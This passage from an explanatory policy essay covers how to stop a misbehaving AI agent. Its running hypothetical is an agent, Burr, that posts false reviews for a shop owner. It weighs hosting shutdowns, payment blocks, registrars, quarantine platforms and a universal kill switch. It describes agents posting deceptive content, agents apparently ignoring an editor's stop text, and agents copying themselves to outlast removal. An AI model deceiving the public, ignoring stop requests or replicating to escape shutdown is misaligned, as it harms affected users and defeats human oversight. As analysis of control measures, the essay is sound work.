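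These rates are higher than a real website should expect, because the experiment made sure the text reached the agent. A real agent might skip the page, or convert it into a form that omits the text. The researchers ran each combination only once, tested only web agents and did not measure whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded. Newer models may respond differently. On Wikipedia, an editor's stop text apparently failed to stop TomWikiAssist.

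### Agents with no model provider

If Ines runs Burr on a downloaded model, no model provider can ban her or search its logs for the testimonial. The platform can still close Burr's accounts, but it needs Ines, or one of the services she relies on, to stop the program.

A hosting company has the most direct control over a rented server. It can disconnect the machine from the internet within minutes and preserve the disk for investigators. But it sees little of what the program is doing, so it depends on outside evidence, and a customer's competitor could send a false complaint. Before disconnecting a server, the company should ask the complainant for exact times, network addresses and copies of the posts, and check them against its own traffic records.

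Blocking payments takes longer to have an effect. If Ines has paid for the server until the end of the month and her card company blocks her on the 3rd, Burr could run for nearly four more weeks. A block could still stop an operation that constantly buys new servers, phone numbers and accounts. Blocking Ines's card would also stop her from buying stock for her shop, so the card company should have evidence of more than one false review before it does so.

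The shop's domain registrar, the company that registered its internet address, could suspend the domain. Burr would then lose the inbox it uses to confirm new accounts. But accounts already logged in could keep posting, as in the Russian bot farm case, and customers waiting for repairs would not be able to email the shop.

If the agent runs on a computer in Ines's home, no hosting company can shut it down. Her internet provider could disconnect the house, which would also cut off anyone who lives with her, or the police could seize the computer with a warrant. If the agent had spread to strangers' computers, the FBI might be able to get the kind of warrant it has used against botnets.

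*Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 report by Anthropic that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If an agent starts one new copy a day and each copy lasts three days before a hosting company removes it, about three copies will be running at any time. Faster removal reduces that number, but the activity ends only when someone stops whatever is making the copies.

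Data centres can prepare to stop agents. In September 2026, Nvidia announced a platform that confines each agent to an isolated area and can quarantine it if it tries to leave. The quarantine is controlled from separate hardware, so the agent can't switch it off. But the owner of the computer has to install the platform, and an operator who wants to avoid being stopped won't install it.

### One stop mechanism or several

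A universal stop mechanism would let an authorised person halt an agent everywhere with one command. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry that would provide part of this through a "legal kill switch", which revokes an agent's authority to act. Revocation would signal other registered systems to refuse the agent, but it would not by itself end the program on Ines's server.

A single stop command has an advantage when an agent is spread across several services. Suppose an agent has five parts, each controlled by a different company, and each company stops its part nine times out of ten. If their failures are independent, all five parts stop only 59% of the time. Adding more companies makes a complete halt less likely unless some of them can stop the same part.

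But a single command would also make a mistake or an attack much more damaging. A thief who gained the authority to use it could shut down thousands of shops' agents the week before Christmas and demand payment. A government could use it against agents that publish leaked documents. The US export order of June 2026 cut every customer off from two Anthropic models, and most of those customers had nothing to do with the government's concern. A registry also can't stop agents whose operators never registered them.

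People will sometimes depend on an agent that needs to be stopped. If an agent reorders medicine for a clinic, cutting it off could leave the shelves empty a week later. Its operator should decide in advance how to stop it safely, for example by having it finish the current order, send the list of outstanding orders to a named employee and refuse new work. Staff should practise placing orders by hand. An outsider who stops the agent without knowing who depends on it or how to stop it safely can do more harm than the agent would have done.

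A single command to stop agents makes sense within one organisation. A company that runs agents should be able to stop all of them, including their helpers and timers, and should test that control regularly. The company knows which of its agents a clinic needs, and it bears much of the harm if it stops them by mistake.

It is safer for each organisation to control its own stop, but organisations need a faster way to coordinate. Platforms, hosting companies and model providers could agree on a standard request for a temporary stop, which would identify the activity, include the evidence and set an expiry time. Each company would still decide whether to act, so a false request could take down an entire agent only if several companies accepted it.
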